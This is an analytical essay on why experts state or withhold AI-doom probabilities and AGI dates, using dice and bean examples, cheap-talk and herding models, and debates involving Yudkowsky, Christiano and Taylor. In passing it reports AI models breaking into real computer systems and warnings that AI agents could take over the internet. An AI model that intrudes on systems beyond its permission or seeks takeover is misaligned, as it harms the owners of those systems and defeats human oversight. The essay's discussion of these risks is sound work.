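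Yudkowsky and Soares take the same position in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on their book's website. They distinguish easy predictions from hard ones. Leo Szilard's 1939 warning to the American government about nuclear weapons was right, even though he could not have said that the first would be ready in six years. They say dangerous AI is likewise coming, that nobody knows when, and that people must act anyway.

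Another of Yudkowsky's readers illustrates this reasoning with a 20-sided die rolled until it shows a 1. The 1 will come up eventually, but nobody can say on which roll. The average wait is 20 rolls, and it is still 20 just before the 1 appears. Nothing in the earlier rolls shows that the 1 is near. So someone can reasonably be sure that an end will come without knowing when.

But the player can still give odds. The chance of rolling a 1 is 5% on each roll, about 51% within 14 rolls and over 99% within 100. Uncertainty about timing justifies declining to predict which roll will be a 1, but not declining to give a probability for each roll.

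Yudkowsky could answer that nobody knows how many sides the die has in the case of AI. A player who thinks a die is equally likely to have 6, 20 or 100 sides can average the chances for all three, which gives about a 45% chance of rolling a 1 within ten rolls. But this figure depends heavily on which dice she considered, and for AI that choice would be guesswork.

Yudkowsky argues that AGI will come eventually because people keep trying, they make progress, and human brains prove that general intelligence is possible. Szilard and the Wrights are good precedents for that claim, but not for the book's further claim that everyone will die. A review in Lawfare objects that this further claim depends on open questions: how hard it is to give an AI the right aims, whether an AI with the wrong ones could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system.

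Even someone who accepts the whole argument may need a rough timeline. Yudkowsky borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers spotted aliens who would land in thirty years, people should start preparing today, but how they should prepare would depend on the time available.

Suppose you're playing a dice game in which rolling a 1 kills you, and you can try only one of two plans for escaping. The slow plan takes ten rolls and always works. The quick plan takes three rolls and works 65% of the time.

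| Die | Chance of surviving with the slow plan | Chance of surviving with the quick plan |
|---|---|---|
| 20 sides | 0.95¹⁰ = 60% | 0.95³ × 0.65 = 56% |
| 6 sides | (5/6)¹⁰ = 16% | (5/6)³ × 0.65 = 38% |

The slow plan is better if the die has 20 sides, and the quick one is better if it has 6. Choosing between a ten-year research programme and an emergency treaty is a similar problem. Yudkowsky advises adopting a policy that works with no more than two years' warning, which is a sensible precaution but rules out any plan that needs ten.

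### Counting the first guess repeatedly

The dialogue also has a character, Humbali, who keeps telling Yudkowsky to move his estimate towards Open Philanthropy's in case he is wrong. Humbali has already moved his own towards the opinions of the people he spends time with. Yudkowsky refuses, and says that Cotra's report didn't change his estimate at all. He barely denies that this is arrogant. But his refusal keeps his estimate independent of other people's, which makes it suitable for including in an average.

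A critic on LessWrong uses a jar of beans to explain why they hate the term "p(doom)". One person guesses that the jar holds 1,000 beans. The world's leading expert on counting beans is about to write 5,000, but sees the first guess and writes 3,000 instead. That may well improve her own guess, but the average of the two guesses falls from 3,000 to 2,000 because the first guess now counts twice, once directly and once through its influence on hers.

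The effect grows as more people join in. Suppose four experts announce a p(doom) in turn. The first thinks it is 10%. The other three privately think it is 50%, but each moves halfway towards the average of the figures already announced before speaking.

| Speaker | Private estimate | Average heard | Figure announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | none | 10% |
| Second | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Third | 50% | 20% | 35% |
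| Fourth | 50% | 25% | 37.5% |

The private estimates average 40%, but the announced ones average about 28%. The first speaker's opinion has 55% of the weight in the announced average when it should have 25%. If he had spoken last, the others would have announced 50%, he would have said 30%, and the average would have been 45%. A newspaper reader who sees four experts between 10% and 37.5% would not guess that three of them privately see a 50% chance of doom.

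This is a good argument against averaging public p(doom) figures, but a weaker one against stating them, because experts could write down their estimates before anyone speaks, or give both their own estimate and one adjusted for other people's opinions, as Hinton did. One commenter adds that an adjusted figure still includes some of a person's own thinking. He says his draws on comparisons he chose, such as what happened when humans met Neanderthals, and that leaving it out would lose that work.

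Unadjusted figures can also distort an average. The LessWrong critic says that whenever he tries to tell a concrete story in which superintelligence goes well, he fails, so the number he would contribute is 100%. He knows that this isn't a sensible probability, and his considered estimate is much lower. One common way of pooling forecasts averages the logarithms of the odds, and a single 100% makes that average infinite, so the pooled forecast would be certain doom regardless of what everybody else thought.

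### Eleven to one

The critic would rather people told each other what they had learned. He imagines a man called Gloomer, who is pessimistic by nature and starts out at 99 to 1 that humanity will go extinct in his lifetime. Gloomer then hears of a promising technique for making AI safe. He judges that he was 11 times as likely to hear such news in a world where people survive as in one where they don't. This ratio is the strength of the evidence, and dividing his odds by it gives

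99/11 = 9, or 9 to 1 for extinction.

If someone asks for his p(doom), Gloomer says 90%, a number that mostly reflects his temperament. A listener who thought the chances were even would probably become more worried, though the only thing Gloomer has learned is good news. If he instead told her about the technique he had learned of, and she agreed that it favored survival by 11 to 1, her odds of extinction would fall from even to 1 to 11, or about 8%.

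The method still relies on subjective numbers, including the 11. Someone with a different theory might give the same technique no weight, as Yudkowsky does with friendly chatbots. The method also works only if the listener hadn't already heard of the technique. Otherwise she would be counting it twice, the same mistake as with the beans. A listener who can't judge the science at all has to take somebody's word for the 11. Yudkowsky would sometimes withhold the evidence as well, if it might help people build AGI.

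### Can anyone check an unspoken forecast?

*Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, a May 2022 post by the LessWrong user Jotto999, describes an imaginary financial pundit who keeps saying that something bad is brewing and that nobody can predict recessions. Whenever the market falls, he reminds people that he warned them. Jotto999 wants the clear, numerical forecasts that researchers need to measure accuracy, and adds that forecasters who want credit must publish them in advance and make enough of them to rule out luck.

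Yudkowsky, for example, argued that the dates in Cotra's report were too late, and he seems to have been right. By 2026 a forecast centred on the 2050s no longer seemed plausible, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, and most of the debate ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. But his "well before 2050" could have meant 2025 or 2040, so nobody can tell how much better his judgment was than Cotra's. One of his defenders concedes that he deserves no public credit for calling other people's timelines too long without saying by how much. Readers can't rely on his earlier forecasts either, since *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* found his record, which includes some dated predictions, worse than expected.

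He did make one guess in the 2021 essay that was more specific. He suspected that the design behind GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, would stop improving not far beyond that level if developers only made it bigger. Later models far surpassed that level, but developers also changed how they trained them, so he can argue that nobody ran the test he described. The guess was still specific enough for readers to debate whether it was wrong.

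Yudkowsky refuses to give a number, but he still appears on lists of p(doom). Astral Codex Ten (2023) listed him as someone who "seems to think >90%". His own writing is partly responsible. In an April Fools' post called *Death with Dignity*, he told readers to think about survival in terms of log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. Doubling the odds always adds the same amount on this scale, whether they go from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 or from even to 2 to 1. A commenter said the post had made p(doom) predictable. Yudkowsky replied that it was about *changing* the log-odds and never gave an absolute number. That is true, but he also calls survival remote, so readers can tell roughly how low he thinks the odds are.

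A conditional figure would be more exact than such hints, but people have to agree on the condition. One suggestion is to ask for the chance of doom if someone builds superintelligence soon with current techniques. A commenter on *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* objects that developers will use different techniques by then, so the answer could greatly overstate the danger.

Paul Christiano, who also fears an AI takeover, pressed Yudkowsky for a prediction in September 2021, when they and Cotra argued in an online chat about how suddenly AI would become powerful. They later published the transcript. Christiano expected AI to improve fairly smoothly, as most industries do, while Yudkowsky expected something more like the jump from earlier apes to humans. Christiano said he wished Yudkowsky's view would lead to "some before-end-of-days prediction", meaning some way AI would look different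 before it was too late. Yudkowsky compared the request to asking how *Homo erectus* would affect global warming.

Cotra then asked both men for probabilities on whether AI, if it improved itself from below human ability to far above it, would take two hours, two years or something in between. Christiano ruled out two hours because he thought a slower version would come first. Yudkowsky agreed that a slower version would come first and said they differed on whether it would come more than two years earlier, so the question narrowed the disagreement even though he gave no probabilities.

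Christiano's willingness to use figures also helped Yudkowsky. Christiano had estimated that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, was five or six years ahead of the previous trend. After Yudkowsky questioned the unit he was using, Christiano rechecked the data and raised his estimate to about ten years, which he agreed was a lot bigger. The new estimate fit Yudkowsky's belief in sudden jumps better than Christiano's belief in smooth progress.

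Yudkowsky had asked the panel of AI researchers for short-term predictions, and he demanded the same of Open Philanthropy in his dialogue. He can say that they, unlike him, claimed to know the timing, but his claim to know the ending is at least as bold. He explained that he had so little to offer Christiano because both of them predict the near future by extending current trends, and their stories differ only once the world starts to end.

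## What does a writer gain or lose by being specific?

Yudkowsky told Christiano that he had little to offer because their views differed only about the end of the story. Other people have a figure in mind and must decide whether to publish it. A researcher who privately puts the risk at 30% can say so, say 10%, call the risk serious or keep quiet, and her choice can affect her career. Career incentives may also change what she believes, which is a separate problem.

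### Who wants a number?

Coxon's warning spread widely even though it gave no figure. Hubinger's 10% then gave journalists a figure to ask other experts about. Harford is unsure why Hubinger's post provoked such a strong reaction, and wonders whether it was the timing, soon after the break-in at Hugging Face, or the "maniacally cheery exclamation mark".

Campaigners may care more about who gives a warning than about the number in it. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligence, responded to Coxon by saying that the people building the technology admit it could threaten humanity's future. He didn't need a percentage to make that argument, and including one would have given his opponents something to dispute.

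Whether a researcher publishes a probability, and which one, can affect her funding and how colleagues see her. If she works on preventing an AI catastrophe, publishing a risk of 0.01% weakens the case for funding her work. If she publishes 99.9%, funders may conclude that the work is hopeless. Refusing to give a p(doom) may look evasive on LessWrong, while giving one may look unscientific in a university department.

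The head of an AI company has more to lose than to gain by giving a number. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned. An executive who has said "20%" can expect journalists, regulators and perhaps opposing lawyers to ask why he is building something with a one-in-five chance of ending in disaster. If he says only that the risks are serious, he can still show later that he gave a warning. An employee who gives a figure risks his job, or at least an awkward conversation with his manager. Hubinger published his figure while still working at Anthropic. According to IBTimes Australia, he added that the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

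### Why a slanted writer stays vague

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents an economic model in which someone who knows the truth is imprecise on purpose. This sender gives a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that matters to both. The message affects them only through that decision, and the two want similar but not identical things. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of an adviser who always wants interest rates a little lower than the central bank does. She'll tell the bank that inflation isn't really a problem, rather than admit that she loves cutting rates.

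Suppose the sender is a writer who knows the true probability of an AI catastrophe, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She wants readers to believe a figure 0.1 higher than the truth, perhaps because she thinks people react too weakly to danger. Her readers want to believe the truth, and they know about her bias.

Exact figures can't be credible here. If readers took the writer's numbers at face value, she would add 0.1 to each. If they learned to subtract 0.1, she would add 0.2. But she can still credibly tell them whether the risk is low or high, provided the dividing line is at 0.3. Readers who hear "low" know the risk is between 0 and 0.3, so they estimate it at the midpoint, 0.15. Readers who hear "high" estimate it at 0.65.

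To see why the line has to be at 0.3, imagine that the true risk is exactly 0.3. The writer wants readers to believe 0.4, and the two messages miss that target by the same amount:

0.4 − 0.15 = 0.65 − 0.4 = 0.25.

If the line between "low" and "high" is at 0.3, the writer never gains by using the wrong word. When the true risk is 0.2, she wants readers to believe 0.3, and "low" brings them closer to that than "high" would. When the risk is above 0.3, "high" serves her better. A line at 0.5 would fail because readers would take "low" to mean 0.25 and "high" to mean 0.75. If the risk were 0.45, she would want them to believe 0.55, which is nearer to 0.75, so she would say "high" when the correct word was "low".

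She can't have a third message either. For her to be indifferent at each dividing line, every range has to be 0.4 wider than the one below it, just as the upper of the two ranges is 0.7 wide and the lower is 0.3. Three ranges would need at least 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, but the scale is only 1 wide. A writer with a smaller slant can be more informative, and with a slant of 0.02 she could use five messages. With a slant of 0.25 or more, she couldn't credibly say anything. Readers can also always ignore every message, in which case she may as well say the same thing whatever the truth is, which economists call babbling.

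The vagueness hurts the writer as well as her readers. With two messages, the readers' average squared error is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. The writer's error, measured from the belief she would like them to have, is about 0.041. If she could commit to telling the exact truth, their error would be zero and hers would be 0.1² = 0.01. She would prefer that, but readers have no reason to trust a promise that she would want to break as soon as she saw the figure.

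Applying this model to writing about AI risk is an inference. Nobody knows the true risk, and real readers don't know a writer's slant. They often can't agree on whether a given executive is trying to frighten or calm them. The model still helps in thinking about two things.

A number can be as vague as a word. In the model, the writer can say "73.2%" instead of "high", but readers who know her slant would learn no more from it. A reader who suspects that Hubinger wants to alarm people might take his 10% to mean only that he is worried.

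How much to trust alarm or reassurance also depends on who is giving it. If an executive wants readers to believe the risk is 0.1 lower than it is, his dividing line moves to 0.7. His reassuring message then covers every risk from 0 to 0.7, so it gives readers little information. His alarming message covers only 0.7 to 1, so they should pay attention to it. For a campaigner who wants to alarm people, reassurance is the more informative message. The exact thresholds depend on the invented slant of 0.1, but the asymmetry doesn't.

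### Following the crowd or leaving it

A forecaster who doesn't want to alarm or reassure anyone may still want to look competent. Economists have found that this can lead her to make forecasts that are closer to other forecasters' or further from them.

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models managers who copy one another's investments and ignore their own information to protect their reputations. The model assumes that able managers tend to see the same thing, so if the second manager contradicts the first, employers will suspect that at least one of them lacks ability. In a comment on the paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that this assumption is usually unnecessary, because a strong prevailing opinion is enough to make managers copy one another.

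Suppose everyone thinks there is a 70% chance that some AI model will pass a difficult test this year. A forecaster does her own research, which is right 60% of the time, and it suggests that no model will. Her chance of a pass is now

(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.28/0.46 ≈ 61%.

She still thinks a pass is more likely than not. If her reputation depends on whether her "yes" or "no" is right, she will say "yes", just as she would have if her research had agreed with everyone else, so nobody learns what she found. If the prevailing opinion had been 55%, the same research would have lowered her estimate to 45% and she would have said "no". *Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani) found the same tendency in a laboratory, where people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain.

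This is also a reason to publish probabilities. If she published 61%, readers could see that she was less confident than the crowd. But she would need an employer who grades probabilities with a proper scoring rule, rather than just asking whether she was right.

Publicity creates the opposite pressure. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) describes economists who all have the same expectations but deliberately publish different forecasts. A hundred forecasters might agree, for example, that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in 2030, a 30% chance in 2035 and a 20% chance in 2045. Everyone who names the right year shares the publicity. If all hundred say 2030, each has a 50% chance of a hundredth of the publicity, or 0.5% of it on average. Anyone who switches to 2045 has a 20% chance of getting all of it, which is worth forty times as much. People keep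 switching until 50 say 2030, 30 say 2035 and 20 say 2045, so newspaper readers would see disagreement even though all hundred forecasters have the same expectations.

In a working-paper version of their study, Laster and colleagues analysed 1,197 forecasts from the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*. In these, 129 firms predicted the next year's American economic growth between 1976 and 1995. The researchers expected industrial corporations, which use forecasts in their own planning, to care most about accuracy, and independent consultants to care most about publicity. The independents' forecasts differed from the consensus by an average of 0.82 percentage points, and the corporations' by 0.37. The independents also made the largest errors. Standing out was generally a poor way to be accurate, since the consensus outperformed all but one of the 38 firms with long records.

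Such errors did forecasters little harm because the press wrote about each year's winner and seldom about the losers. Harford tells a similar story about Roger Babson, an early twentieth-century forecaster. His Newtonian method of predicting the economy didn't work very well, but advertising his successes did.

Employer type explained only a tenth of the variation in how far forecasts strayed from the consensus. Some independents may have strayed because they used unusual methods or were overconfident, and Laster and colleagues admit that their evidence of strategy is indirect. *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* gives another reason for caution. It found that individual forecasters change their predictions too much, including people who don't consider themselves professionals, many of whom presumably have no clients to impress.

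Ottaviani and Sørensen showed in 2006 that a contest can also lead forecasters with different private information to exaggerate it. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines reputation and competition in a single model. Which of the two affects forecasts more depends on how the audience rewards forecasters.

The contest is a plausible model of AGI dates, because people can eventually see who was right. Someone who names an unusual year could become famous if AGI arrives then, though she also has to consider how a wrong forecast would hurt her. The contest is a poor model of p(doom), because nobody would be left to reward a correct prediction of extinction. Laster and colleagues mention another idea that fits p(doom) better, the "Rolodex hypothesis", in which journalists looking for a range of opinion keep calling the same reliable optimist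 and pessimist, whether or not either is ever right. If so, people with extreme forecasts should always be extreme in the same direction, as Yudkowsky and LeCun have been for years, but people who sincerely hold extreme views would be just as consistent.

Herding is as hard to recognise. Moving towards her colleagues' estimates should make a forecaster more accurate if she does it because they may know something she doesn't, but it makes her less accurate if she does it to look well informed. Hinton's 10 to 20% is the good kind of herding, because he gives it out of respect for his colleagues' opinions. Someone afraid of looking foolish could publish the same number, and most people don't explain theirs as Hinton did.

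### Milder words for the press

Coxon says that people at the top of AI companies understate the danger in public. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* quotes his post, in which he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but that he hears the same people express fear in private. He didn't name them or report any figures they had given in private, so outsiders can't check his claim.

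Some of these executives have said alarming things in public. Amodei has given a range of 10 to 25%, and he warned in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within months, according to Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end*. Altman told officials at a G20 meeting that some things would go very wrong in cybersecurity unless people acted fast, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. In July, Amodei, his co-founder Jared Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among those who signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The statement says that society may need the option of buying time to deal with emerging risks, according to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, but it gives no numbers for those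 risks.

Coxon doesn't deny this. He told Axios that serious leaders in the industry are on record as expecting "the potential for human extinction", so his complaint must be about degree. Amodei has given figures, but Altman and Hassabis have said only that the risk is above zero, and an executive who privately thought it was 2% or 40% could say the same. If leaders are softening their views, leaving out a figure lets them do so easily without lying.

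The Crawford and Sobel model offers one reason people might be franker in private. Colleagues at the same company want much the same things, so they have little reason to slant what they tell each other. A simpler explanation for why private remarks sound more alarming is that people exaggerate among friends. A frightened remark over lunch isn't a considered probability, and the milder version in the newspaper may be closer to what the speaker would bet on.

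Public statements can also be more honest than private ones. Goltsman and Pavlov (2008), in *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences*, study the model with more than one receiver. Suppose an executive wants investors to believe 0.1 less than the truth and regulators to believe 0.1 more, and cares equally about both. He would slant his message if he spoke to each group privately. In a single public statement, the two slants cancel out, so his best choice is to tell the truth.

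### Does danger sell?

Other critics suspect the companies of making AI sound *more* dangerous than they believe it is. Fortune reports that sceptics see the warnings as part of a push to make the products seem all-powerful. Some cynics quoted by the Los Angeles Times think the biggest companies want regulation because it would hinder new competitors. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told Gulf News that extinction scenarios are tempting for AI companies because they help to "recruit certain types of folks".

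A warning that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone is less plausible as a sales pitch than a claim about what AI can do. Customers may like a powerful product, but they presumably also want one that its maker can control. Shortly before Coxon resigned, OpenAI told journalists that its latest model amounted to AGI, and Altman gave his cybersecurity warning the same week. Someone trying to sell the model might say both things, but so might someone who believed them.

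The suspicion about regulation is better founded. A slowdown that applied to everyone would leave the leading companies in the lead, so they could sincerely fear AI and still benefit from slowing it down. But they can call for a slowdown without giving a probability of extinction, as "Pacing the Frontier" does.

Coxon's career supports the recruitment theory. He left OpenAI for Anthropic because Anthropic was known for its work on safety. Its warnings therefore probably helped recruit him, but they would have done so whether or not the people giving them were sincere.

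He insists that his post was "not a marketing stunt", and he has some evidence. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he had been at Anthropic for four months and would have needed six for any of his shares to vest. He said he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Economists distinguish such evidence from cheap talk because an insincere person would be less willing to give up the money. He still owns shares in OpenAI, which would rise in value if the sceptics are right that warnings about AI's dangers help to sell it. But he accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, which is hard to see as an advertisement. Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he believes what he says, but much weaker evidence about whether he is right or what motivates the executives he left behind.

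### Telling the two accounts apart

If leaders are hiding their fear and if companies are exaggerating the danger, we should expect different things to come to light.

| Evidence | If leaders soften their views | If companies exaggerate |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates in private emails that come out in court | Higher than the same people's public ones | Lower |
| Anonymous surveys of staff | Higher than signed statements | Lower |
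| People who leave and sell their shares | Become more alarming in public | Become less alarming |

Emails would be the best evidence, if they contained estimates of the same outcome over the same period. Survey answers would be easier to collect. Samuel Marks, a colleague of Hubinger's at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He may be right, and senior staff probably know the most about the technology. They probably also own the most shares, so either their knowledge or their financial interest could explain a similar pattern in their public statements. A survey would need to be anonymous and ask about both rank and shareholding.

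Coxon and Hinton both warned the public as they left their companies, but this is weak evidence that people soften their public statements while employed. The most worried people may be the most likely to resign, and newspapers rarely interview people who leave for unrelated reasons. Comparing what one person said before and after leaving would be more useful, but Coxon had no well-known public position before he resigned.

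A company's actions can also show whether it fears extinction, since pausing work costs money, unlike issuing a warning. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some evaluations in the summer of 2026, but they did so after their models had broken into real computer systems. A company with no fear of extinction might have done the same to avoid another embarrassment. A pause before any such incident would have been better evidence of fear.

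The planned share sales may provide another test. A company that sells shares to the public has to describe the risks to investors, who can sue if it misleads them. Lawyers tend to list every danger they can think of, so the word "extinction" would prove little by itself. They would probably cut a stated probability because it would be much more informative.

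## Do writers' motives distort the estimates themselves?

Incentives can affect what people believe as well as what they publish. A lawyer who cuts a probability from a share prospectus changes what investors read without changing what the company's executives believe. In *motivated reasoning*, however, a person reaches a belief partly because they want it to be true or because somebody rewards them for holding it. A researcher who reasons this way can report her credence honestly and still mislead herself and her readers.

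### Who gains from an early date

In a 2019 essay, Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called short AI timelines a scam. She described an organisation that expected AGI within about 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret because publishing them might help somebody build it sooner. Her colleague admiringly called this a really good lie because nobody could disprove it.

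Taylor's main argument is that an AI project looks more valuable if AGI is close, so people who promise early results tend to raise more money. The neuroscientist Henry Markram predicted in 2009 that he would simulate a human brain by 2019. His Human Brain Project got €1.3 billion from the European Union but never simulated one.

Fear of a rival can raise money too. In 1982 the Japanese government began the Fifth Generation project, a $400 million attempt to build intelligent computers. American companies responded by forming a research consortium, and the Defense Department started its own large programme. By 1992 the Japanese project had largely failed, and some American computer scientists then admitted privately that colleagues had perhaps exaggerated the threat to get more research money from Washington. Taylor heard a similar argument in conversations about AI risk, that others would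 soon build AGI carelessly and so "we" had to build it first.

Taylor also thinks AI researchers punish dissent. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus recalled that after he attacked the field's methods in 1965, his colleagues in AI at MIT "dared not be seen having lunch with me". Her recent example is the psychologist Gary Marcus, who said that deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, could not reason properly. LeCun and others answered that they had said so for years and that Marcus should offer a solution. Taylor points out that they didn't say he was wrong. If critics must offer their own plan for building AI, every acceptable criticism comes with a new reason to think AGI might be near.

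Some dissent may never be published. A well-regarded person in AI safety discouraged Taylor from writing about the technical arguments at all, in case readers who thought them through might speed up AGI. Taylor blames motivated reasoning, and doesn't think most of the people involved are consciously lying. She describes her evidence as highly suggestive but not proof.

### The case against Taylor

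Scott Alexander objected to Taylor's use of the word "scam" for people who honestly report biased conclusions. He expected that she would be offended if he called her a liar and then explained that he only meant she had biases like everyone else. He also thought she could have written an equally convincing essay about bias towards *long* timelines. A list of the pressures on one side isn't enough to establish the net direction of the bias.

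Other readers described the opposite pressure, toward distant dates. One said that distant dates were the respectable view among AI researchers, who associated early ones with hype. The field had been through "AI winters", when funding collapsed after researchers failed to deliver what they had promised, and those who remembered them had good reason to be modest. Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and the roboticist Rodney Brooks had all said publicly that AGI was far away. Zachary Lipton, one of the academics Taylor quoted against Marcus, complained that she had left out the context. He was considerably more sceptical than Marcus of AGI arriving soon. Taylor added a note to her essay.

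Her defenders and critics never agreed about secrecy. One critic compared AGI to nuclear weapons, saying that scientists who openly discussed whether a bomb was possible might have helped somebody build one. Another reader suggested a compromise in which a forecaster publishes her full probability distribution and says how much of it comes from private reasons and how much from historical base rates. Outsiders could then score the forecast, though they would still have to trust the forecaster about the reasons.

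Rohin Shah agreed that funding pushes timelines shorter and thought the effect was quite strong, but he didn't accept the treatment of Marcus as evidence of it. He then did what Taylor was complaining about, writing that he gave short timelines a significant probability but wouldn't explain why, because his reasons were too complicated to convey in a few words.

### Do forecasters expect AGI just in time to save them?

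People have tested one suspicion about motives. In 2007 the writer Kevin Kelly proposed the "Maes-Garreau law", that people predict a wonderful technology will arrive at the latest date they could still live to see it. Pattie Maes of MIT had collected predictions of when people would copy their minds into computers. She found that the dates matched the years in which the forecasters would turn seventy, but nobody kept the data.

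*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) looked for the same pattern in forecasts of human-level AI. Their database had 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave some kind of date. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the year by which the forecaster gave a 50% chance of human-level AI if they stated one, and the midpoint if they gave a range. In 55 cases they could also estimate when the forecaster would die.

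Only 12 of the 55 predictions, or 22%, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The graph covered thirty years on either side of that date. If predictions were spread evenly over those sixty years, about 17% would fall in the same ten-year band, so 22% is little evidence of wishful thinking.

In a second check, AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* tests whether forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. If they did, a 30-year-old would predict a wait of about fifty years and a 70-year-old a wait of about ten, so age and predicted wait would have a strong negative correlation. The actual correlation was −0.017, close to zero. AI Impacts notes that the law could still hold for the predictions Maes collected about copying minds, because copying a mind might save someone from death, whereas human-level AI by itself wouldn't. To test for wishful thinking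 in another way, it suggests checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner.

Armstrong and Sotala did find some support for a different suspicion, that people always predict AI will arrive in 15 to 25 years. Such a date is close enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but far enough off that nobody can prove her wrong during her career. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). Fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than amateurs.

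Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, discovered that this conclusion came from a spreadsheet mistake. The database had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person reached a date, so the inventor Ray Kurzweil, among others, appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Both accepted the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by profession.

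| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, but they no longer look alike. Armstrong still saw a preference for dates 10 to 25 years ahead in every group except the last. That preference is only weak evidence of a motive, since an honest guess about a technology nobody yet knows how to build could easily fall in the same range. The predictions also all date from 2012 or earlier, before the systems that now influence people's timelines existed.

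### Who makes the estimates

AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to put AI 10 to 25 years away. Their stake in their own projects may have biased them, but people who already expect AGI soon are also more likely to work on it. People also choose whether to publish a forecast, and according to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, those who made public statements predicted earlier dates than similar people who answered surveys. Anyone who learns about AI from published forecasts will therefore get an earlier date than the field as a whole would give, even if nobody has distorted an estimate.

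Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to p(doom) in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They say that many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that their colleagues reinforce this belief. They consider it rational for someone who thinks a technology is terrifyingly powerful to fear that it will do terrible harm. They also say that claiming a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the cause in the smaller AI safety community.

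Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect forecasters of bias, because many belong to effective altruism, a movement that takes extinction risks seriously, and because a high p(doom) may draw people to forecasting. The results of the 2022 tournament don't fit this well, since the superforecasters' estimates were far lower than the AI experts'. Selection may still have raised the superforecasters' estimates, in which case unbiased estimates would be even lower.

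Nuño Sempere, a member of the Samotsvety forecasting team, made a related case from inside the effective altruism movement. He takes AI risk seriously but thinks that anyone who gives a 70 or 80% chance of catastrophe within our lifetimes is probably wrong. He particularly worries about how the community selects its arguments. Its members have spent years looking for reasons to fear AI, and no group has put the same effort into finding reasons not to. A newcomer who reads everything available will find more arguments for doom, and probably better ones, whether or not doom is likely. Sempere compares this to how Christian apologists have built up arguments for their faith.

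A defender of the high estimates replied that an imbalance in the search for arguments matters less as a field gets older. Ten times as much searching on one side makes a much bigger difference when people are looking for the tenth argument than when they are looking for the thousandth. By then a reader can judge the arguments instead of wondering what everyone has missed. He also thought that members of the community look for flaws in their own reasoning more than apologists do.

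Sempere also noticed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the community lives, often come to think the risk is higher. He attributes at least part of this to social pressure. But they should also raise their estimates if the experts there have good arguments, so the observation fits both explanations. It would help to know whether people who move away lower their estimates again, which would suggest social pressure rather than good arguments.

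Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend work by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, who study AI safety as an *epistemic culture*, a community with its own ways of producing and accepting knowledge. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* traces how the field's ideas develop and spread through online community-building (careers advice and web forums), AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Forecasts can therefore help recruit future forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this culture with the wider scientific community, which relies on peer review. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly suggests that by building their own intellectual world, researchers avoided academia's drawbacks but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

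Some people try to correct for these distortions. One employee of a careers organisation in the effective altruism movement finds the alarming arguments persuasive but lowers his estimate to about 5% because of worries like Sempere's. He realised that lowering estimates this way might reward exaggeration. Another member thought the incentive could exist but had seen no sign of anyone acting on it.

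### Motives for a low or late estimate

Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that forecasters may also have reasons to *underestimate* the risk. They find those reasons less persuasive and set them aside, which fits their view of who bears the burden of proof. Anyone who wants to know how large the risk is needs to consider the reasons to underestimate it as well as the reasons to overestimate it.

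Money is the most obvious motive that could distort an estimate. Suppose an engineer at an AI company has $5 million in shares that she would lose by leaving. If she comes to believe that her work has a 10% chance of killing everyone, she may have to choose between the shares and her conscience. She would be much more comfortable believing that the chance is 0.1%.

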